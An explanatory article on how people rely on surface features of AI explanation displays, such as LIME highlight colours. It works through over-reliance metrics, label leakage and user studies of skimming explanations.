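# How people use surface features of AI explanations, such as highlight colours, as shortcuts

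## Explanation displays, shortcuts and reliance

An explanation display is material shown beside or over an AI system's answer to justify it, such as coloured words, a bar chart, a paragraph of reasons or a list of citations. Designers add these displays largely to help people notice when the system is wrong. But close reading takes effort, and people can instead base their decision on one visible property of the display.

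A surface feature is a property of an explanation display that anyone can notice without judging its content, such as the dominant colour, the length of the explanation or the number of citations under it. A shortcut is a rule that leads straight from a surface feature to an answer. For example, a program might classify a film review as positive and highlight ten of its words, eight in blue for positive sentiment and two in red for negative. A reader who sees mostly blue might then answer "positive" without reading the review. This shortcut, choosing the answer whose colour covers the most highlighted words, is called a colour count here. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave participants a display of this kind, with darker shades for the words that weighed more in the program's answer.

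Summarising earlier research, Lai and colleagues write that people who lack the motivation or ability to analyse an explanation make a quick judgement instead, and tend to assume that a system that explains itself deserves trust. This is an interpretation of people's behaviour, and there is little direct evidence that anyone counts highlight colours.

### From deleted words to coloured words

The colours come from a feature attribution method, which scores how much each part of the input pushed the model towards or away from its answer. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, name LIME and SHAP as the two most widely adopted methods for explaining a trained model. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is older and easier to follow. It queries the model many times and needs no access to its inner workings.

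Suppose a review contains two words that matter, "wonderful" and "dull", and the model gives these probabilities that the review is positive (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the review | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Both words present | 0.70 |
| "Wonderful" deleted | 0.25 |
| "Dull" deleted | 0.90 |
| Both deleted | 0.45 |

LIME fits a simple sum to the right-hand column. Here the sum starts at 0.45, adds 0.45 if "wonderful" is present and subtracts 0.20 if "dull" is present, which reproduces all four rows. The words' weights are +0.45 and −0.20, so "wonderful" gets a dark blue and "dull" a paler red.

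A real review has dozens of distinct words and far too many combinations to try, so LIME samples them. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does. It picks a random number of distinct words, deletes every occurrence of each, and repeats this until it has 5,000 altered copies (the default). It records the model's output for each copy. Then it chooses the weights b that make this total as small as possible:

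Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼzᵢⱼ)²

Here yᵢ is the model's output on copy i, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if word j remains in that copy and 0 otherwise. The factor πᵢ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. With the default setting, πᵢ is about 0.98 for a copy missing a tenth of the original's distinct words, about 0.50 for one missing half, and about 0.02 for one missing nine tenths. The software also penalises large weights slightly, but this has little effect with so many copies. It then shows only the words with the largest weights, positive or negative. Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number because no user could take in hundreds of weighted words.

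SHAP scores each word by averaging the change in the model's output when that word is added to each possible subset of the other words. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as texts get longer, so researchers approximate it for most models. Although LIME calculates its scores differently, the two methods' results can look the same when displayed.

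The evidence supports only partial trust in LIME's colours. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models whose important words they already knew, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. Mardaoui and Garreau later proved that, for some simple kinds of model, the words the model depends on get large weights. But they also found that the weight of one word, "came", went from negative to positive when they changed the setting that controls how fast altered copies of the text lose influence as they get further from the original. That change would have given "came" the opposite highlight colour, and they knew of no principled way to choose the setting. Zia and Malik add that LIME's results are known to vary from one run to the next.

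### What hue and shade encode

Hue usually shows which answer a word supports, and shade shows how strongly. There is no standard for which colour means what. Lai and colleagues used blue for positive sentiment and red for negative sentiment in film reviews, while Ribeiro and colleagues used green for "Christianity" and magenta for "Atheism" in a task about newsgroup posts. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked people to guess professions from biographies. They put red on words that supported the model's prediction, whatever it was, and blue on words that supported any other profession. Many red words therefore indicated a negative review in one study and plenty of evidence for the model's prediction in another.

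Counting coloured words also ignores the size of each weight, which the display shows by shade. If one dark blue word has a weight of +0.45 and three pale red words have weights of −0.10 each, red covers more words, but the weights favour "positive" by 0.15. Repeated words distort the count further. Lai and colleagues highlighted every occurrence of a chosen word, so a word that a reviewer used four times appeared as four patches of colour, though LIME had given it a single weight.

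Even a reader who interprets every highlight colour correctly learns only how the model reached its answer. Chen and colleagues draw on a distinction between how a model decides and how the task ought to be decided, and point out that feature attributions show only how the model decides. To catch an error, the reader has to compare that with their own knowledge of the task.

In the newsgroup example, the classifier was right on 94% of the posts that Ribeiro and colleagues had held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to religion or atheism. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on ordinary web pages about the two subjects. People could see the fault by reading the highlighted words, but would have missed it if they noted only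 which colour dominated.

People with a relevant background sometimes use an explanation display as intended. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten said they trusted the classifier, but the number fell to three after they saw which parts of the pictures drove the predictions. The same paper describes an image model that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one because of its fretboard. The researchers argued that the explanation would raise trust in the model even though its top answer was wrong, because the mistake was reasonable, but they did not test this on users.

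### Four outcomes of a decision

A display can make people agree with both right and wrong answers, so researchers classify each decision by whether the AI was right and whether the person agreed. The following table adapts one from Lai and colleagues.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person agrees | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person disagrees | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

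Over-reliance is the share of an AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. Some papers call it overtrust or false trust. Under-reliance is the share of the AI's right answers that the person rejects. Appropriate reliance requires accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies often measure those two abilities separately.

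Suppose two readers each judge 20 reviews with help from a model that is right on 15 and wrong on 5.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right answers | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Accepts wrong answers | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Under-reliance | 7% | 27% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 20% |
| Final accuracy | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one. A and B therefore both get 15 answers right: A accepts correct advice 14 times and rejects wrong advice once, while B accepts correct advice 11 times and rejects wrong advice 4 times. B catches most of the model's mistakes, which A almost never does, but B also rejects more of its correct advice.

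The general formula shows why accuracy hides the difference. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, u is under-reliance and o is over-reliance, then in a two-answer task

accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

Over-reliance lowers a person's accuracy only in the cases the model gets wrong, a share (1 − p) that shrinks as the model improves. A person who accepts everything from a model that is right 95% of the time is also right 95% of the time, despite over-reliance of 100%. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that accuracy may rise because people have become better at telling right advice from wrong, or simply because they accept more of the right advice.

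The overall rate of agreement with the AI is no better a guide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only the AI's wrong answers, but 33.3% if they override only its right ones.

Papers count over-reliance in different ways, so their published rates should be compared with care. A person who already held the AI's answer has not necessarily relied on it, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" only for people who start with the right answer and switch to the AI's wrong one. If Reader A had first judged the reviews alone, got three of the model's five failures right, and then switched to the AI's answer on two of those three, A's over-reliance would be 67% by this narrower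 definition and 80% by the broad one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives a formula that divides such switches by all the cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed. If A had also disagreed at first with five of the model's right answers, that formula would give two in eight, or 25%, for the same behaviour. Of the 22 studies in that review, ten used the broad definition, ten used one based on the person's initial answer, and two used another scheme.

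*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several looser tests of overreliance. One is whether people accept advice more often than the system is right, and another is whether they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. Reader A relied too much by the first test, accepting 90% of the answers from a model that was right 75% of the time. A passed the second test because A accepted 80% of the wrong answers and 93% of the right ones.

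### Reported trust and actual reliance

Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the system. Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. The two can differ, for example when someone has to use a tool they distrust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which treats trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, cites earlier findings that people may take advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. Even asking people whether they would rely on a system in future only measures what they say they intend to do.

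Designers want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how likely the AI is to be right in each case. A single rating at the end of a session cannot show that. An average of 4.5 out of 5 could come from users whose trust fell whenever the AI was wrong or from users whose trust never changed.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which students who read AI explanations reported high trust and scored well but still missed many of the AI's errors. Eighty university students each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with advice from an AI that was right on six and wrong on four. The twenty students who read explanations written by a language model as well as the AI's answers rated their trust at 4.45 out of 5. They scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for students who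 saw only the AI's answers and 60% for the AI itself. They agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones.

Those explanations did help. Students who saw them corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for students who did not. The 52.5% left uncorrected is not a measure of over-reliance, because the questions had several options and a student could reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong one. But a designer could not have learned from the trust rating or the accuracy score that more than half of the AI's errors ended in a wrong answer.

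In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing an explanation afterwards left accuracy at 48.8%, while their stated confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

Explanation displays can also change people's decisions regardless of whether the AI is right. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined separate assessments of each car's photographs and specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments matched, which meant agreement between them was no evidence that the AI was right. Participants who could see the assessments agree followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions.

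## Why counting colours looks accurate when the model is usually right

A colour count usually gives the same answer as the model, because the colours come from the model. If the model is right in most cases, a person who counts colours is too, but they also repeat most of the model's mistakes.

### Seven blue words and three red ones

Suppose a film review contains ten highlighted words, seven in blue for "positive" and three in red for "negative". The table gives weights that LIME might assign to those words for two different models (all the numbers are invented). LIME adds the weights to the baseline, and if the total is above 0.50, the model's answer is "positive".

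| Word | Colour | Weight in Model A | Weight in Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | blue | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| charming | blue | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| clever | blue | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| warm | blue | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| lovely | blue | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| good | blue | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| likeable | blue | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| dull | red | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| slow | red | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| thin | red | −0.02 | −0.10 |
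| Baseline | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | | **0.80** | **0.26** |

The same seven words are blue and the same three are red for both models, so counting colours gives "positive" each time. This matches Model A's answer but not Model B's, which is "negative" because its red words have a total weight of 0.45 and its blue words only 0.21.

A lopsided colour count is a safer guide to the model's answer than a close one. With a baseline of 0.50, three red words outweigh seven blue ones only if the average red word weighs more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as much as the average blue word. In Model B it weighs five times as much. For four red words to outweigh six blue ones, the average red word only has to weigh more than 1.5 times as much.

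The baseline can matter more than any of the colours. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes a model that classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME's baseline was 0.91, and the weights of the five words it selected were all smaller than 0.04 in magnitude. Even if all five had been negative, the total would have stayed above 0.70.

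The same model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", and the only notable negative word was "sucks", at −0.23. A reader who counted two blue words and one red word would arrive at the model's answer, although many people would call the sentence negative.

### How often the count is right

Take a task with two possible answers. Let a be the probability that the model is right, and q the probability that the majority colour matches the model's answer. The count is right if the model is right and the colour matches, which has probability aq. It is also right if the model is wrong and the colour does not match, because the only other answer is then the correct one. That has probability (1 − a)(1 − q). Adding the two gives

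accuracy of the count = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

With q = 0.95, the results are as follows.

| Model's accuracy (a) | Count's accuracy overall | Count's accuracy when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 0.815 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.05 |

As the model's accuracy rises, counting colours goes from 50% to above 90% accurate overall, but it always catches only one in twenty of the model's errors. Anyone who followed the count would therefore have an over-reliance of 95%. Researchers can expose the habit by showing equal numbers of right and wrong predictions (a = 0.50), as Lai and colleagues did with film reviews, because the shortcut then does no better than guessing.

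The count is also less accurate than simply accepting the model's answer, provided the model is right more than half the time. The gap is

a − [aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)] = (1 − q)(2a − 1)

which comes to 3.5 percentage points at a = 0.85 and 4.5 points at a = 0.95.

These figures assume that the majority colour matches right and wrong answers equally often. The count is more accurate if the colours are more mixed when the model errs. Let r be the chance of a match when the model is right and w the chance when it is wrong. The count's accuracy is then ar + (1 − a)(1 − w). With r = 0.95 and w = 0.70, it catches 30% of the model's errors, and its overall accuracy is 62.5%, 85.25% and 91.75% for the three models in the table. The count is now slightly more accurate than the model that is right 85% of the time, but still less accurate than the one that is right 95% of the time. That model makes so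 few errors that the count rejects more right answers than it catches errors.

In Lai and colleagues' randomly sampled reviews, the colours were more mixed when the model was wrong. About 64% of the highlighted words supported the model's answer when it was wrong, compared with about 78% when it was right. These percentages are shares of words, so they do not give r or w directly.

### Ten cases without an error

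Users learn little from experience about how counting colours can mislead them, because the model is rarely wrong. If cases are independent and the model is right with probability a, the chance of meeting no error in ten cases is a¹⁰, which is about 20% for a model that is right 85% of the time and about 60% for one that is right 95% of the time. Most users of the more accurate model would therefore finish ten cases without the shortcut ever leading them to accept a wrong answer.

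Ten checked cases without an error are weak evidence that a model is reliable. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a standard formula for the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after k such cases: 1 − 0.05^(1/k). For ten cases, this is 26%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 cases in a row without an error. The formula also assumes that someone checked every case, but a reader who counts colours instead of reading may never learn that an answer was wrong.

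Psychologists have found a related pattern in choices between gambles. When people learn the odds by choosing repeatedly, they consistently act as if they give too little weight to events that have less than a 20% chance of happening, according to *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*. Both error rates above, 15% and 5%, are in that range. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* attributes the effect partly to small samples, in which a rare event often doesn't occur. It adds that long experience may not remove the effect, since people can base a decision on a few recent or memorable episodes. The small-sample problem also applies to AI advice, although gambles differ from it in many ways.

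### Explanations that give away the answer

Label leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the model's answer. Hase and Bansal note that LIME's output can do this directly, because it includes a predicted probability. Colours can also reveal the answer, and q is the share of cases in which someone could name the model's answer from the majority colour alone, without seeing the review.

Leakage spoils a common test of explanations called simulatability, which measures how well an observer can predict a model's output. An observer who sees mostly blue can predict "positive" without having learned anything about how the model works. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. They first ask the observer to predict the model's output from the explanation alone, and count the explanation as leaking if the prediction is right. The observer then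 predicts the output from the input alone, and again from the input and explanation together. Within the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, they calculate how much the explanation improved the predictions. The final score is the plain average of the two groups:

LAS = ½ (improvement for leaking explanations + improvement for non-leaking explanations)

An invented set of 100 explanations shows why the grouping matters.

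| Explanations | Predicted correctly from input alone | Predicted correctly with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 leaking | 63 (70%) | 90 (100%) | +30 points |
| 10 non-leaking | 7 (70%) | 5 (50%) | −20 points |
| All 100 | 70 (70%) | 95 (95%) | +25 points |

These explanations would show a gain of 25 points on the ordinary test. Their adjusted score is only 5, because those that do not reveal the answer mislead the observer.

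Hase and colleagues found a case of this with a language model as the observer. One system wrote explanations for a task about the logical relation between two sentences. The observer predicted 93.7% of the system's outputs correctly, but the explanations' adjusted score was −15.8. Explanations written by people scored +4.3 on the same task and +14.7 on common-sense questions. The measure is approximate. When three of the researchers judged 600 examples in the observer's place, their judgements correlated with the language model's at 0.53 on leakage and at only 0.29 on the explanation's effect.

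The researchers do not regard leakage as a fault in itself. They estimated that human explanations leak about 85% of the time for the common-sense questions and 97% for the sentence task. This is unsurprising because a good reason for an answer tends to reveal it. But leakage was the strongest predictor of how highly crowdworkers rated an explanation. The effect was small (on the sentence task, 3.21 out of 5 for explanations that leaked and 3.02 for those that didn't), but it suggests that people may like an explanation partly because it makes the answer obvious.

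Hase and Bansal ran a test in which leakage could not help. Students saw explanations for some inputs, then predicted the model's output for different inputs or for altered versions of the same ones. With film reviews, LIME raised their accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, but the margin of error was 9.6 points, so the result does not rule out a moderate benefit. With tables of personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points, a statistically significant gain.

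More recent tests use language models in place of human observers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict how other models would answer a new question about a passage. Telling it which word had most influenced the original answer changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Quoting the most influential sentence raised its accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 points. Models' own explanations of their answers can also help. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), they corrected roughly a third of the observers' wrong predictions for the best models.

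Leakage remains hard to remove from these automated tests. One remedy is to replace the names of the answers with neutral labels such as "Class_1", so the observer must learn each label's meaning from the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested an "explanation" that only named the predicted class. It outscored every other method of its type, and they recommend including a similar baseline in future tests.

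### What an explanation can add to a decision

People can predict a model's answer without knowing whether it is right. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, instead value an explanation by how much it improves a decision. Their method requires an unknown fact (such as a review's true sentiment), a set of possible actions, and a score for each combination of action and fact. R(V) is the highest expected score achievable using information V.

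Their first result is that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker:

R(input, prediction, explanation) = R(input, prediction)

Software calculates the explanation from the input and the prediction, so the explanation adds nothing for a person who could extract all the information in those two. If that person also has all the information the model used, the prediction adds nothing either. The majority colour is an even cruder summary than the explanation because it discards the weights and the words.

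Real readers are not ideal, and some may look only at the answer and the colours. For them, the value of a colour count depends on the earlier assumption about q. If the majority colour matches right and wrong answers equally often, then after a match the chance that the model is right is

aq / [aq + (1 − a)q] = a

which is what it was before the reader looked at the colours. Now suppose that the colour matches 95% of right answers but only 70% of wrong ones. For a model with 85% accuracy, a match raises the chance that it is right to 88%, and a mismatch lowers it to 49%. For a model with 95% accuracy, a mismatch still leaves a 76% chance that it is right, so the reader should accept its answer anyway.

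Guo and colleagues separate three quantities that researchers often conflate. The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the information in a case, compared with knowing only how common each answer is. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people miss when they decide unaided. The behavioural value is the measured change in people's scores when they receive the explanation.

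They applied these measures to two earlier sets of experiments. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews without help, so they had much room to improve. Highlights based on a model's weights raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlights on randomly chosen words raised it by 7. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so it is unclear how much the choice of words mattered. In experiments on the sentiment of beer and book reviews, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of these explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions had missed.

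Guo and colleagues also describe how an explanation could help people with limited time or skill by letting them check the highlighted words against their own understanding of the task. Someone who only counts colours skips this check. A more promising display might show information the AI has that the person lacks. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports a crowdsourced experiment in which adding such information to a SHAP explanation improved performance more than SHAP alone or no explanation.

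Extra information can also make decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the benefit of AI advice as the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. In the case it analyses, the penalty comes from treating the advice as independent evidence when it draws on facts the person has already considered. If the overlap is large enough, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse. A reader may make a similar mistake with highlights by taking mostly blue words as confirmation of a "positive" prediction when both come from the same model.

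### When accepting the answer is rational

People sometimes have good reason to skip checking. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when a rational person would accept an AI's answer. It pays to accept if

AI's accuracy ≥ person's accuracy − effort cost / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose a right answer earns £10, a wrong one costs £10, and working out the answer takes effort worth £2. The last term in the formula is then 0.10, so a person who would be right 90% of the time should accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 80% of the time. Under these assumptions, it is always sensible to follow a better adviser, and it can be sensible to follow a slightly worse one. However, the formula uses accuracies for the case at hand, and a model that is right 85% of the time on average may be far less reliable on a sarcastic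 review.

Lijo reaches a similar conclusion about checking an AI's draft for errors. Checking is worthwhile only if the model's error rate exceeds

average time to find an error / (time lost to a missed error − time to repair one found)

If it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to repair it and an hour to deal with one that slips through, the threshold is 5/50, or 10%. A person should then check a model that is wrong 15% of the time and accept the work of one that is wrong 5% of the time. If a missed error takes ten hours to deal with, the threshold falls to about 0.85%, and the person should check both models.

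Underestimating a model's error rate can waste much more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's ten-hour example, someone who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value may save about 12 minutes per task at first but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors come to light. Someone who overestimates the rate tenfold loses about 7 minutes. Lijo tested this only on AI reviewers. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they had the true rate.

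These arguments support accepting a model's answer unchecked when the model is reliable enough and little is at stake, but they support counting colours much less. If the answer is already on the screen, counting takes longer than accepting it and, with q at 0.95 throughout, is right less often. Counting is worth the extra effort only if the colours are noticeably more mixed on wrong answers and the model makes enough errors for that difference to matter.

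## Scanning instead of reading in two studies of AI advice

Counting colours would be a poor way to catch an AI's mistakes, but people may not do it. Two studies observed how people use AI explanations. Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded 26 people thinking aloud as they made decisions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) timed how long 283 online participants looked at explanations. Participants in both studies often skimmed, but skimming did not always lead them to follow the AI.

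### Thinking aloud over red and blue words

Half of the participants in Chen and colleagues' study guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000, using a profile that listed age, education, occupation and similar facts. The other half read short online biographies and guessed each person's profession from five options: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, without learning the answers. They then judged the same 16 in a new order, this time with an AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right on ten cases and wrong on six. The researchers deliberately included more errors than the models usually made, as the models were normally right on 80.8% of incomes and 75.4% of biographies.

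For eight of the cases, LIME produced the explanation, shown as a bar chart for incomes and as highlights for biographies, with red for the AI's answer and blue for any other profession. For the other eight, participants saw the two most similar people in the model's training data, with the AI's answer and the true answer for each. Copying the most similar person's true answer would have given only 63% accuracy on incomes and 60% on biographies, so participants still had to give these examples some thought.

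One participant in the biography task said the interface was leading them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. Another complained that the highlights made them "think less", even when the coloured words were uninformative. A third liked highlights because they helped "speed up my scanning process". These are the participants' own accounts, and the researchers did not report how many others scanned this way.

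Participants who scanned could still read the text. The participant who complained of thinking less also noticed, in a biography of an adjunct clinical lecturer, that the model had picked up "university" and missed "adjunct". In another case, the same participant saw medical words highlighted under the answer "professor", decided that this could be a medical professor, and accepted the answer.

In the biography task, counting colours could at most suggest whether to accept or doubt the AI's answer. A majority of red words supported the profession already printed below the text, and a majority of blue words supported one or more of the other four without showing which.

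### Accuracy with highlights and with examples

The table shows how often participants were right. The figures for right and wrong AI answers follow from counts that Chen and colleagues published.

| | Alone | With LIME bars or highlights | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, all cases | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Incomes, AI right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Incomes, AI wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
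| Biographies, all cases | 60% | 64% | 71% |
| Biographies, AI right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Biographies, AI wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

The income task had only two possible answers, so people who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had chosen the same answer as the AI. When the AI was wrong, this over-reliance occurred 82% of the time with bars and 62% with examples. In the biography task, when the AI was wrong, people also answered wrongly 77% of the time with highlights and 51% with examples. The biography figures are upper limits on over-reliance, because there were five professions to choose from and some people may have chosen a different wrong one from the AI's.

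The bars would have seemed much more helpful if the AI had made fewer errors in the sample. If people had behaved the same way but the income model had had its normal accuracy of 80.8%, they would have been right about 67% of the time alone, 73% with bars and 81% with examples. The bars would have seemed to raise accuracy by six points, even though over-reliance would still have been 82%.

The study cannot show how much of the harm came from the highlights themselves, because no one saw the AI's answer without an explanation. The answer alone might have caused much of the fall in accuracy from 47% to 23% on biographies. Comparing highlights with examples avoids that problem, but the examples included true answers, which highlights cannot supply. The samples were also small, with 39 judgements of wrong AI answers for each task and type of explanation. The fall in accuracy on those cases was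 statistically significant for biographies but only marginally so for incomes, and the researchers call their figures exploratory.

The participants were also unusual in that most had graduate degrees and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. Thinking aloud may have made them more careful, so ordinary users might skim more.

### When intuition overrode the AI

Chen and colleagues found that people overrode the AI if they already had a strong view about the answer, if they disagreed with the evidence it used, or if something suggested the prediction was unreliable. For instance, one participant knew that some truck drivers are paid well and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. People without a strong view examined the explanation more closely. If they found nothing wrong with it, or could not make sense of it, they tended to accept the AI's answer.

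The researchers argue that highlights interfere with readers' own judgement, because the colours lie on top of the text and attract attention before readers have formed a view. The biography results fit this argument. When participants had answered correctly on their own and the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer again in 15 of 20 cases with examples but in only 7 of 17 with highlights. The difference was much smaller in the income task, at 9 of 18 with examples and 6 of 14 with bars. This may be because a bar chart does not cover the facts it explains, but the two tasks also differed in many other ways.

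Inattention explains only some of the errors. People shown highlights gave up a right answer in ten biography cases. In three of these, the participant had a weak view of the answer, and in another three, the participant agreed with the explanation. In the other four, the participant found fault with the highlights, for example because the coloured words were meaningless, but followed the AI anyway.

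Evenly balanced colours could have warned participants that the AI might be wrong. The researchers subtracted the total weight against the AI's answer from the total weight for it, and treated a case as balanced if the gap was among the smallest quarter. The weights were balanced in 41 of the 78 cases where the AI was wrong (53%), but in only 23 of the 130 where it was right (18%). Participants hardly used this information. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer in 22% of the balanced cases and 19% of the others.

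Participants responded much more to mistakes in the examples. In 23 of the 78 cases where the AI was wrong, it had also misjudged both of the similar people shown as examples, and participants answered 20 of those 23 correctly. The AI had never misjudged both examples in the cases where it was right.

In the income task, participants who saw bars were right in 61% of cases. They would have been right in 69% if they had accepted the AI's answer when the weights were lopsided and chosen the opposite when the weights were balanced. But this rule works only because the sample contained so many AI errors. At the model's normal accuracy of 80.8%, the rule would be right about 74% of the time, which is worse than accepting every answer.

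People's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Eleven participants preferred the bars or highlights, ten preferred the examples, and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred bars or highlights were more accurate with examples.

### An instruction that most people missed

Spillner and colleagues set out to study trust but unexpectedly ended up studying attention. They recruited participants through Prolific, a paid research platform, to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. A table gave each student's grades, family background, tuition payments and debts. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. They did this for 15 students without learning whether they were right. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right about 11 of the 15 (73%).

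Seventy-two people saw only the AI's suggestion, 74 saw entries in the table highlighted in green or red, 74 read a text, and 63 saw a bar chart.

In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who saw that explanation and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of all cases, though a sample text in the paper has more than 250 words and would take about a minute to read.

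The researchers first suspected that people were not trying, but the quickest participants did no worse than the others. First choices were right 65.4% of the time when people took less than two seconds and 64.6% when they took more than twenty. For final choices, the figures were 75.1% and 66.8%. This gap does not show that haste improves judgement, because people took about half as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with them, and many of those cases were probably easy.

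Spillner and colleagues concluded that their hidden instruction was a badly designed test of effort. It appeared in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI had agreed. The researchers suggest that people saw no reason to read an explanation for something they already believed.

That criticism is fair. Anyone who read the instruction but refused to give a wrong answer about a student would also have failed the test. Even so, the result is good evidence that most people do not read an explanation closely when the AI agrees with them. It does not show how many would have missed the instruction if the AI had contradicted them, which is when an explanation matters more. It also provides little evidence about highlights, because the researchers added the instruction in a second round of the study, which tested bar charts and texts.

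### How often people switched to the AI's answer

Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones. Accepting every AI suggestion would have given them a slightly higher score of 73%. The researchers infer that people must have learned something useful from the suggestions and explanations, even at a glance. But the average includes people who saw no explanation, and the paper does not report accuracy separately for each display, so the AI's suggestions alone could account for the improvement.

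When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched in 48% of the cases where the AI was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. The 34% is the over-reliance rate under the narrow definition, which covers only people who started with the right answer. By the same measure, over-reliance was 57% (8 of 14 cases) in Chen and colleagues' income task with bars.

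The next table compares each display with the AI's suggestion alone. The time is how long people took to make their final choice. The odds of switching apply to cases where the AI had disagreed with the person's first choice.

| Display | Time taken | Odds of switching | 95% range for the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 1.9 times | 1.5 times | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times | 1.2 to 20.7 |
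| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times | 2.0 to 21.7 |

When the odds of switching rise, the share of people who switch rises by a smaller factor. If a third of people switched without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 1.5 would raise that share to about 43%, and multiplying them by 6.5 would raise it to about 76%.

Highlights, the quickest of the three explanations to take in, had no significant effect on switching. People switched most often with the displays they spent longest on, including in cases where the AI was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read texts switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and 73.3% of cases where it was wrong. People with AI experience were more selective, switching in 51.1% and 36.9% of cases respectively. The time someone spends on an explanation is therefore a poor measure of how critically they have examined it.

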